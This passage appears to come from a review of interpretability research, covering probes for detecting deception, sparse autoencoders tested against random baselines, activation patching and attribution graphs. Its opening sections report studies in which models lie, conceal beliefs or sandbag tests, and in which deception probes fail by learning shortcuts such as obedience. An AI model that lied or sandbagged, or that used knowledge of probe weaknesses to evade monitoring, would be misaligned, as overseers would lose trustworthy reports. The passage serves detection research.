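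*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tests how well a probe carries over to new data. It uses three of the original test scenarios, in which a model reports on its own insider trading, answers follow-up questions about it, or sandbags (deliberately does badly on a test). Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-played deception in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC was 0.874 for the follow-up questions, 0.706 for the insider trading reports and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each scenario scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain the information, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that didn't suit the other scenarios.

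Cooney and colleagues also compared models instructed to lie with models trained to lie. The median balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill method fell from 0.85 on the instructed models to 0.52, close to chance, on the trained ones, but its AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The method still tended to rank lies above honest answers, so part of the problem was the threshold, as it had been for edema at Stanford. The kind of lie also mattered, since the method again did little better than chance when the researchers instructed models to conceal a belief about the user's gender, which was one of the trained behaviours.

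von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the shortcuts behind such failures. They asked models to play characters such as a flat-earther, then tested whether probes could distinguish the characters' false answers from the same models' normal, correct ones. Most probes did well. But the false answers always followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same instruction.

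They also tested whether probes meant to detect truth instead detect whether an answer follows instructions. In one example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appeared in round brackets and the wrong answer, 11, in square ones. The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the false answers as more truthful.

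| Training data | Characters, different instructions | Characters, same instruction | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, including answers that defy instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

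None of the first three probes distinguished truth from obedience. Developers train models to be honest, so the two usually occur together in ordinary data, as pneumonia and scans from Mount Sinai Hospital did. The character tests are open to some dispute, because a model playing a flat-earther isn't clearly lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the model's normal answer as a lie, because it misleads the user either way.

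### Better contrasts and harder tests

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row of the table on simple facts, including cases where the model had been told to give the wrong answer. In those cases the true answer disobeyed the instruction and was very unlikely, so the probe couldn't use obedience or likelihood as a substitute for truth. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data for that purpose. Its score of 0.976 on characters absent from its training data is better evidence.

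Other shortcuts probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both characters' answers followed the same instruction. Like TCAV, these tests can detect only shortcuts that someone thought to check for.

Yoo and Skapars tried to avoid shortcuts without naming them in advance. They split the activations into 100 directions and had a language model describe each one from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it. The language model then judged which directions were likely to apply beyond the role-play data. Restricting the probe to the best 19 raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

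More varied training data would help, but examples of real deception may be scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from as few as one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples raised the AUC by about 0.05 on average. For spam, doubling the number of positive examples by adding ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Using the language model to increase the number ten or twenty times made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the model's writing style.

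Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on data that deliberately differed from the training data, including much longer prompts. Earlier designs did badly on the longer prompts. Averaging scores across tokens can cause this. If ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens but −0.94 in one of 1,000. One of the new designs uses only the highest-scoring tokens, so the surrounding text can't lower the score.

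Kramár and colleagues found that a better probe design was not enough without varied training data, and that their probes still offered little protection against determined attackers. They also paired a probe with a language model that reads the prompt whenever the probe is unsure. When the language model handled about 8% of prompts, the pair made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

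## Sparse autoencoders tested against random baselines

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples, so nobody has to choose a property in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from a language model's activations, and another language model describes each feature in words. These features might include a shortcut that nobody had suspected. But descriptions of features from a language model with random weights can score about as well as descriptions of features from a trained one, so a high score is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

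### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. This can work because only a few concepts matter for any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the concepts by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features.

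Its encoder turns an activation x into a strength for each feature:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Its decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction dⱼ by its strength zⱼ and adding the results to a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero.

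Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). Adding 3 times the first direction to 4 times the second gives (3, 4) exactly, and so does 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature.

Newer designs often replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU instead learns a threshold for each feature. Dictionaries are large in practice; in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers, with about 160 features active at a time in most of their tests.

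### Labels and their scores

A feature starts as a numbered direction with no label. To label it, a program collects the texts that activate it most strongly and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. To score the label, a language model uses it to predict which texts in a new set activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues used 100 texts per feature, half of which activated it, so guessing would score about 0.5.

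The score measures how well the label predicts the feature's activity, not whether the language model uses the feature. A label can also be wrong when the feature is good. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), one feature picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

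In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the SAE equivalent of the weight-randomization test for heatmaps. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. One random version used the weights from before training. Another replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, and a third did this but kept the trained word vectors. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, which removed all information about the text.

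The labels of 100 features from each SAE were scored by fuzzing, a test in which a language model judges from the label whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature. For the largest model, the trained and random versions got overlapping scores, while the control scored near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest model. On measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations, the random versions also tended to be closer to the trained model than to the control.

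Adebayo and colleagues compared two heatmaps of the same picture, but Heap and colleagues trained a new SAE for each version of a model and compared average scores. Two versions could therefore get similar scores even if their features were entirely different. The features did differ, and those from random models mostly responded to one word or a few, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks".

The researchers measured this with entropy:

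H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represented more abstract concepts, but tended to stay low in the random models. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

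The label scores did not show this difference because a feature for a single word is very easy to label. Such features can exist in an untrained model because words stay identifiable after random layers, as they did in ELMo. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions with the same strengths. An SAE may be able to find those too. Some of the structure an SAE finds therefore comes from the text and would be there without training the model.

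The result doesn't hold for every model. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which label scores did distinguish trained single-layer language models from random ones, and another in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. They draw conclusions only about the scores and don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what a model has learned.

### Random networks as a general baseline

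In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately skipped the usual correction for making many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT with random weights. The study tested whether many parts of the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with the review's tone. Several correlations were nominally significant, and a probe predicted the tone with "nontrivial" accuracy. The correlations should no longer be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe's accuracy is harder to attribute to chance, but because the weights were random, it isn't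 evidence of what BERT learns in training.

The paper recommends running the same analysis on random networks whenever someone uses attribution, a probe, an SAE or an intervention to make a claim about a trained one. This needn't take much compute. If the trained network's result beats those of all B random networks, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05. Shuffling the labels, randomizing a single block of layers, or rotating the activations at random takes less compute, but these methods test different things. Randomizing one block, for example, tests whether a result depends on what that block learned.

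*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls this comparison a low bar. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well, and all of them might beat the random baseline.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model intact, which tests whether a good score depends on what the SAE learned. Heap and colleagues tested whether a good score depends on what the language model learned. An SAE with random parts still receives activations from a trained model, so it can capture real information about that model. Qiu's moved boxes were a similar baseline for heatmaps, since the X-ray network stayed the same and only the box's position was arbitrary.

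They began with artificial activations, for which they knew the correct answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs also had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. They then checked whether each true direction closely matched a learned one, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

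When all the true features were equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, perhaps because its strict limit on the number of active features per input allows fewer alternative solutions.

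In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The researchers set the frequencies so that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, which helps explain how an SAE can rebuild much of each activation without finding the rest.

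Nobody knows the true features in real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, so the researchers instead compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. The first had decoder directions fixed at random values. The second could adjust each decoder direction, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The third had a fixed random encoder, so training could change only the decoder and each feature's activation threshold.

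The table gives results for BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma. The probing column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single most relevant feature to detect a concept such as positive sentiment. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature strengths can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language Parisians speak. Its score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone.

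| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' summary, random versions of the SAE had a label score of 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Each comparison uses the random version that did best on that measure. No single random version matched the trained SAE on every measure, and the trained SAE always explained more variance. Across all the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

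The version that did best on labels and editing was also not fully random. Its limit, a cosine of 0.8, allows a direction to be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a learned component. Its cosine with a true feature could therefore reach about 0.6, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any given feature, but this doesn't rule out a useful partial match. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a learned component of about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

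The label score of 0.87 is similarly weak as a random baseline, because labels describe when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and this version's encoder was fully trained. The version with a random encoder is a better test, and only about 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7. Even so, someone who saw only the best-labelled features could easily believe that the SAE had found real concepts.

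An edit that changed nothing would average 0.5 on the causal editing test, scoring 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others. The fixed random decoder's 0.554 is barely better than this. On a later layer of Gemma, even the trained SAE scored only 0.512, so we can learn little about it or the random versions from their similar scores there.

The problem with the metrics is clearest in probing, where the random versions kept much of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. TopK succeeded on the artificial data, but on real activations its partly random versions were also competitive with the fully trained one.

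### Autoencoders against ordinary probes

If SAE features match the concepts a language model uses, the features should make it easier to train a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They selected the features whose activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a probe on how strongly those features were active. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes directly on the model's activations.

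SAE probes gave no advantage on average, even with few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where the researchers thought they were most likely to help. On new kinds of text, they often did worse. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because the French phrase didn't activate it.

The choice of baseline made a large difference. When both probes used only the last token, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probe used every token and the ordinary probe used only the last, the SAE probe won on 19.6%. Giving the ordinary probe every token as well cut this to 8.7%. Without this last comparison, a researcher would have credited SAEs with an advantage that came largely from using more of the text.

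### Features that miss their own concept

Labels come from texts that activate a feature, so they don't show which similar texts fail to activate it. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*). A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

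Most features did well, but some with good labels did not. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain this, since human judges couldn't distinguish 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that succeeded. The study left out rare features and those that needed a long context, so it may underestimate the problem.

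Low sensitivity matters most when someone uses a feature as a detector. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" activates on only some harmful requests, a prompt that doesn't activate it may still be harmful. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with about a million.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which features of TopK SAEs on GPT-2 stayed active. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing dictionary size had little effect. By contrast, Tian and colleagues had found that SAEs with more active features were more sensitive. The studies used different models and ways of producing similar text, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

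Huang and colleagues' explanation is specific to TopK. A feature that only just makes the top k can drop out when a slight change in wording strengthens a competing feature. In their tests, 94.1% of active features nearest the cutoff dropped out after paraphrasing, but only 0.6% of those farthest above it. Training the SAE to keep features ranked above these competitors raised the sensitivity of rarer features by 8.83 points. Allowing more active features had made the rarer ones less reliable but improved reconstruction, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have chosen the less reliable SAE.

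### From finding a feature to changing it

Researchers usually find features by their correlation with some behaviour, then try to change the behaviour by strengthening or removing those features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal, and the model uses only the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. Testing on more ordinary text would not reveal the difference, because the two numbers never vary separately.

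In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 when completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature ranked first by a discovery score barely changed this probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, but they found the same problem across four models. Predictions from gradients were right about whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for predictions from probes.

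The probes did worse than a coin toss partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probes used only the last token, so they predicted no change for any feature that was active only earlier in the prompt. Gradient-based predictions of what happens when a feature is strengthened were also unreliable for very large changes.

Comparisons between edits also depend on how researchers equalize their strength. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers edited a group of features to make Llama 3.1 8B switch between "is" and "are". They calculated the feature strengths in two ways, with the SAE's encoder and with a separate fitting procedure. The encoder's edit switched the answer in 175 of 304 cases. When the fitted edit had the same overall size, it missed 11 of these and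 switched one other. When they scaled the fitted edit to change the model's output probabilities by the same amount as the encoder's edit, the two edits gave matching results in all 304 cases.

Matching the two edits by output uses the result that the experiment is meant to compare, so it can't show that they are equivalent in general. It does show that a small difference between edits can come from the scaling rule. Trained and partly random SAEs have similar causal editing scores, but those scores might also change under a different scaling rule.

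### Whether the metrics or the features are at fault

Kantamneni and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which SAE features were useful. The features helped remove bias from a classifier, find unwanted preferences in a model that rates answers, and stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled examples were scarce. Each study examined a single case, and not all of them compared SAEs with strong alternatives.

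Their own work contains an example closer to the hospital tags on X-rays. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the most useful features responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, with an AUC of 0.82. This led the researchers to check how the texts ended, without their having to suspect punctuation beforehand. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style.

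Another feature, which responded to ungrammatical sentences, helped them find wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. In both cases they later found that an ordinary probe could have revealed the same problem. The SAE was more convenient, because labelled features were already available online, and it also splits the difference between two sets of texts into parts that a person can inspect separately.

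The metrics are clearly flawed in some of these studies. Label scores can't distinguish a feature for the word "papers" from one for an abstract concept, and measuring entropy showed a difference between trained and random models that the scores had missed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of the method. But better metrics wouldn't make the "living room" feature respond to French, or recover the rare features that most designs missed in the artificial data.

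How much these faults matter depends on the use. A feature that misses half the instances of its concept is unreliable for detecting that concept, but it can still point to a shortcut that someone then confirms by other means, as DeGrave and colleagues did when their heatmaps highlighted the markers on X-rays. Features chosen for their effect also do better than those chosen by correlation. In every task and model that Guo and colleagues compared, removing sets of features selected with gradients changed the model's answers on new prompts more than removing sets selected by correlation.

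## Explanations tested by changing the model's internal activations

Activation patching replaces an activation inside a language model and records how the answer changes. Because patching measures the effect on the model itself, it largely avoids the first failure of heatmaps, which could look the same even with the model's weights erased. But a patch can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. One method of searching for the components responsible for an answer also succeeded on a nonsense task. Attribution graphs, the most ambitious of the newer methods, gave their developers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

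### Patching one factual prompt

Suppose a researcher wants to know which activations a model uses to identify the city a sentence is about. They need two prompts that differ in one word, such as "Paris is in" (the clean prompt) and "Rome is in" (the corrupted prompt).

1. Run the model on "Paris is in" and save every activation.
2. Run it on "Rome is in" and record the output.
3. Run it on "Rome is in" again, but at one layer and one token, insert the saved activation from the Paris run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
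4. Record the new output, then repeat for other layers and tokens.

The output is often a difference between two scores, here the score for "France" minus the score for "Italy". The effect of a patch is then

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 6 for Paris and −4 for Rome, and a patch raises the Rome difference to 4, the recovery is (4 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.8. The table continues this example with invented numbers.

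| Patched activation | "France" minus "Italy" | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| City name, early layer | 5.5 | 0.95 |
| City name, late layer | −3.5 | 0.05 |
| "in", early layer | −4 | 0 |
| "in", late layer | 5 | 0.9 |

These results would suggest that somewhere between the two layers, the model moves information about the city from the name to the last word, where it makes its prediction.

Recovery doesn't show which answer's score a patch changed. A patch that lowers the score for "Italy" by 5 has a recovery of 0.5 even if it doesn't change the score for "France". Patching can also miss a component when another one does the same job. Replacing only one of them may change little, just as deleting only "dreadful" made no difference for a review that also contained "awful".

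*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides methods into those that observe a network and those that change it to investigate causes. Patching belongs to the second group, as does amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations. The outlines in guided backpropagation's heatmaps came largely from the scan, but in the patching example, the 6 and the −4 come from the model. A model with random weights would favor "France" after "Paris" only by chance.

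The division in the formula removes some of this protection. Replacing the vector for "Rome" with the one for "Paris" before the first layer makes the two prompts identical, so the recovery is exactly 1 in any model that gives different outputs for the original prompts, even a random one. Researchers should therefore also report the scores before division, and repeat the analysis on random networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

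### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2023, Peter Hase and other researchers tested whether patching shows where to edit a fact in a model. Earlier work had used a version of patching called causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores one activation at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Restoring activations in the middle layers had large effects, which suggested that models store facts there, so a well-known editing method changed the weights of those layers.

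Hase and colleagues edited facts at many different layers. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer would work best, and edits often succeeded where tracing had found little effect. These findings are compatible because tracing measures which activations carry a fact under the trained weights, while editing tests whether changing the weights can produce a different answer. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous fact therefore can't assume that the layer where tracing finds the largest effect is the one to change.

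### A pathway that is normally dormant

An activation encodes many properties at once, so researchers often patch only one direction within it. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and other researchers showed that such a patch can produce an effect that doesn't occur when the model runs normally.

An activation with two numbers is enough to show the problem. Suppose the first number is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second number would change the answer, but it is 0 for every ordinary prompt. Patching along the direction (0.6, 0.8) replaces Rome's score in that direction, −0.6, with Paris's score, 0.6. The activation changes from (−1, 0) to

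(−1, 0) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.28, 0.96)

The second number is now 0.96, and the answer changes. This number is otherwise the same for both cities, while the first number differs between them but has no effect on the answer. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model uses this direction to represent the city. Patching the whole activation would reveal the mistake, because it gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the answer.

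Makelov and colleagues found such cases in real language models, including in factual recall. They also connected the problem to fact editing, and this connection could explain why edits work in layers where tracing finds little.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers explanations most people would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Their reply is a good reason not to reject every direction that meets the definition. But the illusion in the two-number example is still possible, so a successful patch along one direction needs to be compared with patching the whole activation.

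### Circuits and the choice of ablation

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers think performs a particular task. To measure its faithfulness, they ablate (disable) the rest of the model and check how much of the original performance remains. They can ablate the rest by setting its activations to zero, to their average over many texts, or to their values on a different prompt.

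In 2024, Joseph Miller and other researchers found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to such choices. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, because the ablation changes the circuit's task. For example, averages from other prompts about cities still carry the information that a country should come next, so the circuit only has to supply the right one. Replacing activations with zeros removes that information too. The deletion tests on breast scans similarly depended on the choice of replacement.

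### How an attribution graph is built

Patching tests one suspected activation or direction at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that maps how thousands of features combine to produce an answer to one prompt. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Their method begins with the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. They trained a transcoder to predict the MLP's output from its input, so the transcoder's features take over part of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself. In their cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model.

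For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder (10 million features) predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or had more than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, and fix the attention weights at the values the original model used. The resulting model's output matches the original model's exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, much as the cells of a class activation map always add up to the class score, so it is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

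The graph connects the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The connection from feature s to feature t has the value

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the strength of feature s, and w is how much the input to t changes for each unit of that strength. If s has a strength of 2 and w is 1.5, s contributes 3. All the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. This is the same calculation as gradient × input, applied between features instead of between pixels and a diagnosis. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential parts. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

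### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a path from the Dallas features to "Austin" that skipped the Texas features.

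The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. When the researchers then suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Because the original model gave this answer, the result is strong evidence that the step through Texas affects the answer.

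The results for addition were less consistent. For 36 + 59, the graph had one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the total. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

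Broader tests also partly supported the graphs. Across pairs of features, the influence the graph predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature on the later one. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and the local replacement, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over subsequent layers, so the graphs are less reliable for long chains of steps.

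Some of the checks were also lenient. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features that they had assembled by hand, and reported the layer where the change had the largest effect. Agreement on features before that layer can be automatic, because the procedure holds the earlier layers fixed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

### When the graphs give insight

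Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They present their published examples as successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A quarter is a modest rate for a safety check, and it depends on the researchers' own judgement of what was satisfying.

The fixed attention weights cause many of the failures. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because the model had made that choice through attention, which the graph takes as given. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that a later extension made progress on explaining attention but did not usually produce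 simple circuits.

Error terms can hide the explanation too. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The graphs can help researchers find unsuspected problems because they include any active feature, not only those someone thought to look for. But the transcoder is likely to work worst on unusual prompts, which are often the ones a safety researcher most wants to understand.

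A feature's label can be wrong even when its connections are right. Ameisen and colleagues thought one addition feature represented sums that end in 5, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They noticed the mistake only because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. They doubt that labels are any more precise for subjects such as refusals, where no such complete test exists.

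### Work on attribution graphs since 2025

Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes pictures and text, though human experts still have to derive the final circuit from each graph.

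*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's own MLP neurons can describe its computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Using neurons would avoid the errors that come from training a substitute for them. However, Ameisen and colleagues had found that cross-layer transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on their measures of interpretability and reconstruction.

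Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active when a model answered that grass is green. Judging by the texts that activated them most, both seemed to represent green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature was connected mainly to features for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the prompt asked for the code for green.

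The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the effective feature in each of ten groups of similar-looking features. A score of 0 meant it always ranked the effective feature first and 1 meant always last, so guessing would average 0.5. When Claude saw only the texts that activated each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding each feature's connections to later features improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.355. The groups were few and deliberately difficult, but the results confirm that a plausible label is a poor guide to what a feature does.

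*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) builds attribution graphs from parts of a model's weights instead of transcoder features. It describes its explanations as incomplete because nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. It also says that gradients tend to underestimate effects that pass through attention when one token receives nearly all the attention weight. Integrated gradients was designed to avoid a similar problem.

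### Models trained with few connections

Reading the weights directly can mislead, because a large weight may do nothing useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives an example from a one-layer model. After "IN", the strongest direct connection favoured completing the word with "utions", which never occurred in the training data. Connections like this are a side effect of packing many concepts into a small activation. Removing the least effective 70% of the connections barely harmed the model's performance, but the helpful ones still outnumbered the original model's weights.

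Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed the training, forcing most weights to be zero. Their sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed all other activations at their averages. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only a task's circuit severely damaged performance.

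The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list within a list. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that long lists would cause mistakes, and they did, even when the whole model was running. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. Correctly predicting a new error is better evidence for an explanation than a faithfulness score, which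 can change with the choice of ablation.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

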